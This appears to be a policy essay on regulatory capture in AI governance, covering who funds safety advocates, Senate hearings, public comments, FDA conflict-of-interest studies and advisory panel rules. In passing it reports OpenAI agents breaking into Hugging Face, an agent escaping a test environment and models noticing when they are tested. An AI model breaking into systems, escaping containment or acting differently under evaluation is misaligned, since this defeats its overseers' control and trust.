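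Much more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the groups that might review the company's safety claims. METR, one of those groups, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI takes money from large laboratories, and several others have published no policy on gifts from laboratory staff.

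Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Berger argues that philanthropy has to pay for outside scrutiny because government is slow and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the same investigation and spoke at Bernie Sanders's briefing, used to make AI grants at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

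The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a different weakness in this arrangement. If the next wave of donations comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares the situation to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work.

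This kind of dependence could make advocates too mild. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead think the group is ineffective. Critics on the right say donors are pushing governments towards extreme measures, while Elmore says donors withhold money from the people who ask for such measures, so at least one of these accounts is incomplete.

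One recent case counts against the simplest version of Elmore's charge. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, Shakeel Hashim attacked it in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, as too weak. A single article doesn't prove independence, but a network that worked for Anthropic would have had strong reason not to criticize the bill.

### Does extreme risk push out everything else?

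Many researchers who study discrimination, labour and market power object to the advocates' agenda more than to their money. If senators spend a hearing on whether AI could kill everyone, they can't spend it on an algorithm that denies people loans. The critics Lazzaro quotes from Politico's report feared that a focus on long-term danger would divert Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. On this view, the warnings can benefit companies even if the companies don't believe them.

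In the best direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more to begin with.

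The experiments don't settle what happens in a legislature, because people can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. But the record from 2023 shows little crowding out there either. Only one of the nine Insight Forums was about long-term risk, and Biden's executive order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy alongside the one RAND had helped with.

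The autumn of 2026 fits the critics' argument better. The Klobuchar and Cruz bill was about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's leaked draft would also have stopped states from making some rules. People would then gain a narrow federal safety law but lose protection elsewhere. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone there talked about extinction, so the missing laws need some other explanation too. A proper study would compare hearings and bills on discrimination or labour before and after interest in extreme risk rose sharply, and account for which party controlled each chamber, but nobody seems to have published one.

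### The charge as a lobbying tactic

People who want lighter rules have an incentive to talk about the advocates' donors. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the accusation "a convenient line" for the White House's accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Treating safety as only a sales tactic lets opponents avoid answering the arguments for it.

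In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a report on "doomer" funding. The New York Post wrote that donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article deceptive, and the figures support that criticism. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, much of it for global health, and about half of the $2 billion it plans to give in 2026 is going to similar charities. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of everything Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to charity, which they could spend on causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. The Bull Moose Project's figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

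The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, who complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Readers deserve to know who funds his work for the same reason they deserve to know who pays Horizon's fellows, but the grants he complains about are real.

### When company staff quit and warn the public

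Former employees are unusual witnesses because they have worked inside a company and no longer depend on it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Sanders cited in his letter to senators, left Anthropic after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon would have had to stay two more months to receive any shares. Researchers who had left Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares.

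Giving up money makes a statement more credible than words alone. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited eight weeks and been richer. The sacrifice is evidence that Coxon meant the warning, but not that the forecast is right. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. Those shares might gain if Anthropic alone suffered. But Coxon warned about the whole industry, and strict rules for everyone would probably lower the shares' value, so this financial interest conflicts with the warning.

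An insider's observations are stronger evidence than their predictions. Coxon described models that notice when someone is testing them, which people working with the models can observe and others can check. On the central accusation, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure would lead it to cut corners later. A senator could ask current staff about what Coxon observed, but his four months at the company give him only a modest advantage over an outside expert in predicting what it will do.

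Resignations are also a poor guide to what most employees think. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them expect a catastrophe, and five of those resign and speak out. The public hears five warnings and no reassurance. It would hear the same if 500 expected a catastrophe and 495 of them stayed for the money. People who leave can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sacks's suggestion that somebody orchestrated Coxon's exit would matter if there were evidence for it, but even then Coxon would still have given up the shares.

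### Metcalf's argument against safety rules

The fullest academic treatment of the general worry about capture is the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage, and that captured rules would cause specific harms and injustices.

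There are good reasons to accept the claim about vulnerability. Companies hold most of the knowledge, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented, so a useless rule can look successful for years. But a legislator can't decide whether to adopt a rule from vulnerability alone. Take Moss and Carpenter's formula with the numbers used earlier, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4. If capture would cause a loss of 7 and has a probability p, the rule's expected value is 6 − 7p, which stays positive until p reaches 86 per cent. If capture would cause a loss of 15, the rule stops being worth it at 40 per cent. So the argument works only if capture is both likely and severe, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that severe capture is rare.

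A decision to weaken or reject a safety rule may also result from capture. In 2026, companies helped persuade the White House against a longer review of new models, which led to a weaker rule. A legislator who rejects regulation for fear of capture could be giving those companies what they asked for, so a fair comparison considers the risk of capture either way.

Metcalf's argument is about incumbents, and its implications for independent advocates depend on what those advocates do. The R Street Institute calls them the "Baptists" of AI policy, after Yandle's account of sincere campaigners who help others to profit. They make capture more likely if they lend respectability to whatever the leading companies propose, and less likely if they read the drafts closely and object in public, as several did with Anthropic's bill. Which they do depends on whether they can risk offending the companies,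 and therefore on who funds them.

### What would show capture here?

The fellows are the easiest part to study. A researcher could compare offices that asked Horizon for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and didn't. Comparing all offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because senators who already care about AI are more likely to want a specialist. If only the offices that got fellows moved towards bills on extreme risk, the fellows probably caused the shift. To call that influence capture, a critic would also have to show that senators didn't know who was paying the fellows, or that staff kept opposing experts away from the senators.

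The important documents for the executive order are RAND's drafts and whatever else the White House received. If officials also sent the section to civil-rights groups, small developers and sceptics of extreme risk, then chose RAND's version for stated reasons, RAND persuaded them. The complaint of capture is much stronger if nobody outside the network saw the text before Biden signed it, even if everything RAND wrote was sensible.

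The answer to the question about Anthropic depends on cases where its interests conflict with the advocates' beliefs. Coefficient's records of rejected applications would show whether groups that want to restrain Anthropic are less likely to get funding than equally competent groups that don't. If Congress takes up a bill that Anthropic opposes after the co-founders' money arrives, the behaviour of Coefficient's grantees would also help answer the question.

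## Would public hearings and written comments be less open to capture?

Nobody can properly test many claims about influence over AI policy, because the relevant meetings and drafts were private. One remedy would be to hold the meetings in public, or to request written advice and publish it. In the United States, Senate committees already hold public hearings with transcripts, and federal agencies post the comments they receive on proposed rules.

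### What privacy protects

Some facts are dangerous to publish. A developer explaining how its agent escaped from a test environment may have to describe an unpatched software flaw, and intelligence officials can't discuss foreign AI programmes in front of reporters. Competitors could also learn trade secrets. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat calls this the "third-party rationale" for secrecy, meaning that someone else would see the information and use it to do harm. This rationale only justifies keeping those facts private, so a company can show senators the flaw behind closed doors and still argue in public about whether a bill is too strict.

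A broader argument is that people speak more honestly in private. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1974, writing that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over the White House tapes he was trying to keep secret.

Audiences can also make compromise harder. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) models negotiators whose constituents can't be sure of their loyalty. In public talks, a negotiator can show loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would be better for the constituents, so the talks are more likely to fail. Negotiators gain less from posturing in private, but their constituents find it harder to hold them to account.

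This argument applies to bargaining more than to briefings. The guests at the closed AI Insight Forums were mostly there to inform senators, so they had little to concede. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar did negotiate privately over an AI safety bill in 2026, but their talks still stalled.

Private bargaining can also leave people out. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory experiment in which people who had to compete for favours from those in power used private messages to make back-room deals. When all messages were public, people competed less and the outcomes were more equal. A civil-rights group that never saw the Cruz and Klobuchar draft would have the same reason to prefer an open process.

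### When watching experts makes their advice worse

Prat makes a less familiar argument for secrecy. Experts want to look competent, so if their recommendations are public, they may say what people expect a competent expert to say.

In an AI version of Prat's numerical example, a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and half of all evaluators are skilled. Skilled evaluators always recognise a dangerous model but do no better than a coin toss on a safe one. Unskilled evaluators always guess. Finding evidence of danger is therefore a sign of skill. Of the evaluators who find it, 60 per cent are skilled, compared with a third of those whose evidence points to safety.

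Suppose senators see each verdict and later learn whether the model was safe. An evaluator who called a dangerous model safe must be unskilled, while one who warned about it has a two-in-three chance of being skilled. If the model was safe, the senators learn nothing about skill from either verdict. Warning can help an evaluator's reputation and never hurts it, so every evaluator warns regardless of the evidence, and the verdicts are right only half the time. If the senators saw only whether each verdict had turned out right, evaluators would do best by following their evidence and would be right five times in eight.

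The pressure to conform can also push evaluators towards reassurance, if skilled evaluators differ from others mainly in recognising safe models. Secrecy helps only when one verdict is a much better sign of skill than the other. In this example, evaluators would still advise honestly if their verdicts were published, provided that skilled evaluators raised false alarms on no more than a quarter of safe models. Publishing the verdicts would then also help senators identify the skilled evaluators.

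The theory gives closed briefings only limited support. In Prat's model, the person relying on the expert doesn't see the recommendation, but senators at a closed briefing hear all of it. A closed briefing removes only the pressure from other audiences, such as employers, colleagues and the press. Prat also finds that publishing advice is more likely to cause conformity when people rarely see its consequences. It may take years to learn whether a forecast of catastrophe was sound, so an expert can gain more by giving a respectable answer than by being right.

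Prat's results favour delayed publication over permanent secrecy. In Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, officials keep the working papers for a decision private until they have carried it out, and then release them. A Senate committee could likewise publish a transcript after a fixed period, with any security details removed.

However, Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that knowing the consequences can make advice worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and needlessly delaying a safe one does 1. The expected harm is 10 from release and only 0.9 from delay, so the public should want a delay. But an expert who wants a record of correct predictions will call the model safe, because that prediction is right nine times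 out of ten.

### The Senate's open hearings

Public testimony lets rivals and critics respond to specific claims. IBM's witness could oppose Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency at the same hearing, and anyone could compare that request with his later change of mind. The public can't respond to what he told senators at the first Insight Forum, or compare it with his later statements, because that session was closed.

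Altman's testimony opened a series of six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented:

| Category | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Brad Smith of Microsoft |
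| Technology industry and research | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Other academics | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| Government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Leach's claim that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is stronger than the full witness list supports. Leach at one point counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives, but on the full list eight of the 21 witnesses (38 per cent) were purely from the technology industry, and adding the three who were partly from it brings the share to just over half. Their interests also differed. Three of the eight ran deepfake-detection companies, so they could profit from rules that Altman's company might dislike.

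The witnesses still came from a narrow range of groups. The first three hearings, which dealt with AI regulation in general, had nine witnesses, all from technology companies or universities. No labour union or civil-rights group testified at any of the six hearings. If media firms count as business, as in the earlier count for the Insight Forums, at least 11 of the 21 witnesses (52 per cent) came from business, against 44 per cent at the forums. Unions had 13 seats at the last eight forums. The closed forums therefore heard from a wider range of groups than the open hearings, although 21 witnesses is a small number and other committees also held hearings.

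Witnesses at the hearings did face much more scrutiny than guests at the forums. The hearings lasted fifteen hours for 21 people, or about 43 minutes each including senators' questions, while guests at the fourth forum had at most seven and a half minutes each. At the first forum, senators couldn't ask any questions.

### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Leach read the testimony for ideas that both sides shared, marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on how participants understood AI. Three assumptions stood out.

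The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said AI tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable" of this. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Stuart Russell, who wasn't a company witness and wanted strict regulation, was also optimistic, putting the value of general intelligence at at least $14 quadrillion.

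Many participants also treated the development of AI as inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in development but said he didn't think it would happen.

The last assumption, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build technology that promotes American values, and that rules should protect the country's lead. Senator Chris Coons, for example, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

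Leach argues that these ideas made strict rules seem unreasonable before anyone had debated them. That would be agenda-setting, and it could happen in public. The quotations show that senators and companies shared the ideas, but not that senators got them from the companies. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did at the third. Coons also spoke at the first, long before Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia warned at the fifth against copying China's approach to regulation. The senators may have picked up these ideas from industry earlier or from newspapers, or worked them out themselves.

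Leach also looked specifically for dominant ideas that relied on visions of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, so finding them is less surprising. The study doesn't report how often each idea came up or was challenged. An idea that helps companies may also be true. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, still proposed licences for high-risk AI despite the shared assumptions.

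A stronger test would compare what senators said before and after hearing from companies, and check whether those who attended more hearings changed more. Researchers could do this with the hearing transcripts, which are public.

### Who sends agencies evidence?

Written comments avoid one problem with hearings because anyone can submit one without an invitation. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in written comments on AI. They collected 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or request for information) from ten federal agencies and used a language model to find every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments.

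They expected that companies might use comments for information capture, by supplying so much technical material that officials came to depend on it. But companies cited less than most other groups. A typical business comment of average length cited about four sources. The table compares the other groups at the same length:

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to business | Sources in a typical comment |
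|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gap was wider for research. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil-society groups cited more than three times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations and coalitions cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so businesses may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them. An official who read only the businesses' own comments would underestimate the industry's effort.

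Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. They found that 38 of the 779 commenters, about 5 per cent, made 55 per cent of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. If a small set of organisations has too much influence over the evidence, that set includes civil-society groups and universities as well as companies.

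They find little support for the idea that comments alone give companies an information advantage. This is a fair reading of the citations, but citations are an incomplete measure of information. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing and still tell officials something they can't learn elsewhere. A comment with 50 citations may include only sources that support its author's case.

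Holding length constant also misses one form of information capture, in which a company overwhelms an agency by writing much longer comments. The researchers also removed supplementary attachments, which could hold much of that extra material. They had good reasons for both choices, because they wanted to know what commenters themselves relied on, but the result provides little evidence about the effect of volume.

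The study also can't show whether any comment changed a rule. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. Companies also have other ways to reach officials. A firm that can meet a White House adviser may put little effort into its written comment, in which case the comment would understate its influence.

### From comment to rule

Other fields have final rules to study, and the results are mixed. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that only business comments influenced the content of final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no matching change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love thinks helps the agencies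 defend the rule in court. A company's name in the official explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company influenced the rule.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split 29 proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and checked what happened to each. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest. But among obligations in the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Obligations with opposing comments were about as likely to change as those with supporting ones.

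Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter had addressed. The agency may have reconsidered them on its own, or someone may have persuaded officials in a private meeting. Readers of a public comment file can't rule out private influence unless officials also have to record their meetings.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, shows that public comments can constrain a government only loosely. The administration received more than 10,000 responses, from technology giants and start-ups to ordinary citizens (Carvao, 2025, *People have spoken about Trump's AI plan. Will Washington listen?*). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that companies broadly wanted light regulation but disagreed about much else, while civil-society groups emphasised risk and accountability. The final plan went further than commenters had suggested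 on speeding up permits for data centres, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*.

Days before the plan came out, the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups said that "Big Tech interests" had written it. Their statement shows that the open consultation hadn't convinced them the process was fair. It is weaker evidence of capture, because they couldn't yet have compared the final text with the comments.

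### Who can afford to take part?

Very few people answer these consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three on AI, which drew 510 submissions in Australia, 73 in Colombia and 326 in the United States. The American consultation, on open-weight models, drew roughly one comment for every million people. None of the three governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what they heard.

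Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and firms only 9 per cent, so companies didn't dominate by number. But counting comments gives a worried artist's paragraph the same weight as a long submission from a company's lawyers. Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. About a third of the individuals in the American consultation were anonymous, so nobody can check whether they had ties to a company.

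Consultations can also be only partly open. Australia published 447 of its submissions but didn't name the 549 people who took part in its round tables and online town hall. California's expert group on frontier AI received more than 60 responses to its draft report. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, but the group summarised the responses without saying who had made each point. So readers can't trace a change in the report to the organisation that asked for it unless that organisation published its own response.

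Fan and Yao argue that the main inequality arises before officials read any comments. A 200-page rule can contain hundreds of obligations, and a commenter has to find the one that matters, understand it and propose something better. A large developer can pay specialists to do this for every rule, while a small company or tenants' group may learn of the rule after the deadline.

Publishing testimony and comments lets opponents answer a company's claims and lets researchers check whether its requests appear in the final text. But it doesn't pay for the opponents' time or get them invited to testify. Federal law requires many advisory committees to have balanced membership, but a Senate committee has no such duty when it chooses witnesses.

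## How can governments choose experts without favouring large companies?

In October 2026 the White House asked a council made up almost entirely of business leaders to assess the risks of AI. The request came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the study would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

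The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) will produce the study. When President Trump named its first 13 members in March, 12 came from business. According to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, they included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. Earlier councils also had company members, but those were mostly heads of research and chief technology officers. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* gives the numbers, leaving out the chairs:

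| Council | Members | University researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

The March list had nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) noted the absence of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But leaving out those developers doesn't remove their interests from the council, because Nvidia sells them chips and Oracle rents computing power to OpenAI. The White House said it would appoint additional members, and the president's order leaves room for 11 more. Staff at a federally funded research centre write most of the council's reports, so the study may be more independent than the membership suggests.

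### Disclosure and recusal

The least restrictive rule lets anyone advise as long as they declare their interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. American criminal law bars executive branch officials from taking a substantial part in matters that would directly affect their finances. The nominee for US Chief Technology Officer promised to obey this rule in a letter published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025).

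Agencies can waive the rule. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the test the Food and Drug Administration has used for its outside advisers. The financial interest must be so small that it is unlikely to affect the adviser's integrity, and the agency's need for the adviser must outweigh the possible conflict.

David Sacks worked on AI policy in the White House under such waivers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he kept hundreds of technology investments while helping shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws. He no longer holds that job but co-chairs PCAST, and his firm has a stake in the AI coding company Replit, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

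The waivers disclosed Sacks's interests, so critics could examine them, but they also let him work on the subject where those interests were greatest. Recusal is useful when an official can hand one contract or one company's application to a colleague. It makes little sense for an AI adviser with investments across the industry, who would have to stay out of most of the job. In that case, the government has to grant a waiver, have the adviser sell the investments, or choose a different adviser.

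What experts disclose also depends on which ties the form covers. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves but may help to run a group that does. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one such representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

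Representatives often didn't disclose these links at the meetings. The FDA's form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 per cent of the page space and never mentions an adviser's organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the links changed any votes. For AI, their findings suggest that officials should ask who funds an expert's employer as well as who pays the expert. This would apply equally to a university laboratory with Google grants and a safety group that depends on one foundation.

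### Are all ties equally bad?

FDA committees also provide some of the best evidence on whether financial ties affect advice. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had no financial ties with members tied only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

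She reported the results as odds ratios. If 60 per cent of members with no ties vote for a drug, their odds of voting for it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A group with an odds ratio of 1.49 would then have odds of about 2.2, so 69 per cent of its members would vote for the drug. The last column below applies the same calculation to each group, using 60 per cent only as an example.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor |
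|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Members of FDA advisory committees with financial ties only to the sponsor leaned towards approval, and those who sat on the sponsor's advisory boards leaned much further. Pham-Kanter found no detectable lean among members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who received fees from both were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

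These results don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. The results also don't prove that having several ties is harmless. Based on the p-value of 0.48, I estimate that the true odds ratio for members with ties on both sides could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor.

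Other studies of the same committees found less evidence that conflicts affect votes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak link. According to Pink Sheet, the group concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes, but it still wanted those with large conflicts to step aside. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but a link to votes against approval using a broader one. It also found that members' expertise explained their votes better than their finances did.

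A ban on every tie would therefore remove many advisers who show no sign of bias. "We will lose some good along with the bad," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media. The FDA could manage without them fairly easily, because only about 13 per cent of members at a typical meeting had a reported conflict. Ties are probably more common among AI specialists, so a total ban would exclude a larger share of them. Pham-Kanter's numbers support a narrower rule that would exclude people who depend on one affected company, especially its paid advisers.

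Her result about competing ties may not apply to most AI bills. When the FDA approves a drug, the maker gains and its rivals usually lose, so an adviser paid by both has conflicting interests. But a bill that makes every frontier developer pay for outside tests burdens them all, so a professor who consults for OpenAI, Google and Meta could have three reasons to want it weakened. Several ties are more likely to offset each other on a question that divides the companies, such as whether to exempt open-weight models.

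### A legal duty of balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies its balance requirement to the whole committee rather than to each adviser. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) explains that membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and that no special interest may have inappropriate influence. Committees must normally announce their meetings, admit the public and make their papers available.

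The Act is expensive to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, 1,029 committees reported spending $395 million in 2011, an average of about $384,000 each. Nearly half of the money paid for federal staff to support the committees.

The Act also has exemptions, and the Department of Homeland Security used one for the AI Safety and Security Board it created in April 2024, citing the sensitive nature of the subject (Federal Register, 2024). According to the Future of Life Institute, the members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. Company executives held 13 of the 22 seats. The other nine members included civil-rights leaders, academics and public officials, but no union had a seat.

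The department invited so many executives because the board was meant to advise on AI in services such as power, transport and communications. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) shows that the department wanted companies that run such services as well as those that build AI. Secrecy can also be justified when members discuss weaknesses in a power grid. But a balanced group can keep secrets too, so secrecy doesn't explain why the department needed an exemption from the duty of balance. It could have closed the sensitive sessions and followed the rest of the Act.

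The board published a voluntary framework in November 2024. The following March, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board along with several other advisory bodies. It had lasted less than a year, too short a time to judge whether the chief executives' advice served the public or themselves.

PCAST shows how loose the duty can be where it does apply. Trump's order for the council also requires members to "have diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The Act doesn't specify which differences matter, so a White House lawyer could argue that chip makers, software companies, nuclear start-ups and a quantum physicist are diverse, while a union could answer that almost all of the members run or finance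 companies.

Courts have sometimes enforced it. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because all its members came from law enforcement. But somebody had to sue first, and the commission still published its report, with a disclaimer. A lawsuit is therefore a slow way to correct a panel that may finish its work in 120 days.

The Act does not bind Congress. Congress can choose to apply it to an advisory body of its own, but rarely needs to. A senator who invites three people to speak for an hour doesn't have to balance the views, open the meeting to the public or publish anything.

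### Keeping company staff out

The European Union's AI Act creates a panel of up to 60 experts on general-purpose AI, each of whom must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. Members must also publish a declaration of their interests. They advise the European Commission on which models pose serious risks and can send it formal alerts about them. The Commission invited applications in the summer of 2025.

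Because company staff are excluded, nobody on the panel works with an unreleased model every day. The law partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Scientists can then see a company's test results without the company having a seat on the panel. This works only if the scientists know what to ask for, and a developer's own staff would know that better.

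Independence from companies also doesn't make a panel neutral. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a study of the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias", where a member is already so convinced of a view that new evidence may not matter, as a separate problem from money. A scientist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, or spent years dismissing the danger, could pass every financial test and still have this bias. Recusal would exclude almost everyone with a strong opinion, so it is better to appoint people with different convictions to the same panel.

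### Open calls and reserved places

Officials who choose from the people they already know tend to choose prominent people. An open call gives others a chance to apply. The United Nations used one for its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places. Members serve as individuals and must declare their interests, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.

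The limit on affiliation stops Google or Microsoft from filling the panel, but industry could still fill it if 20 companies supplied two members each. The selection rules also spread the seats among countries. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Despite the fair selection method, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against them.

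An open call without reserved places can still produce a lopsided group. In 2018 the European Commission used one to choose 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the members, complained that industry dominated the group and that only four members were ethicists. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, and he said other members had the term "red lines" removed. This is one side of a dispute within the group, but he identifies a specific change and who wanted it.

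The EU's AI Act has since separated scientific advice from the representation of interests by creating an advisory forum, open to companies, alongside the scientific panel. The forum must balance commercial and non-commercial members and, among the commercial members, large and small companies. If it had 20 seats split evenly at both stages, large companies would get five. This rule is easier to check than the American phrase "fairly balanced", though someone still has to decide whether a start-up funded by Microsoft counts as small.

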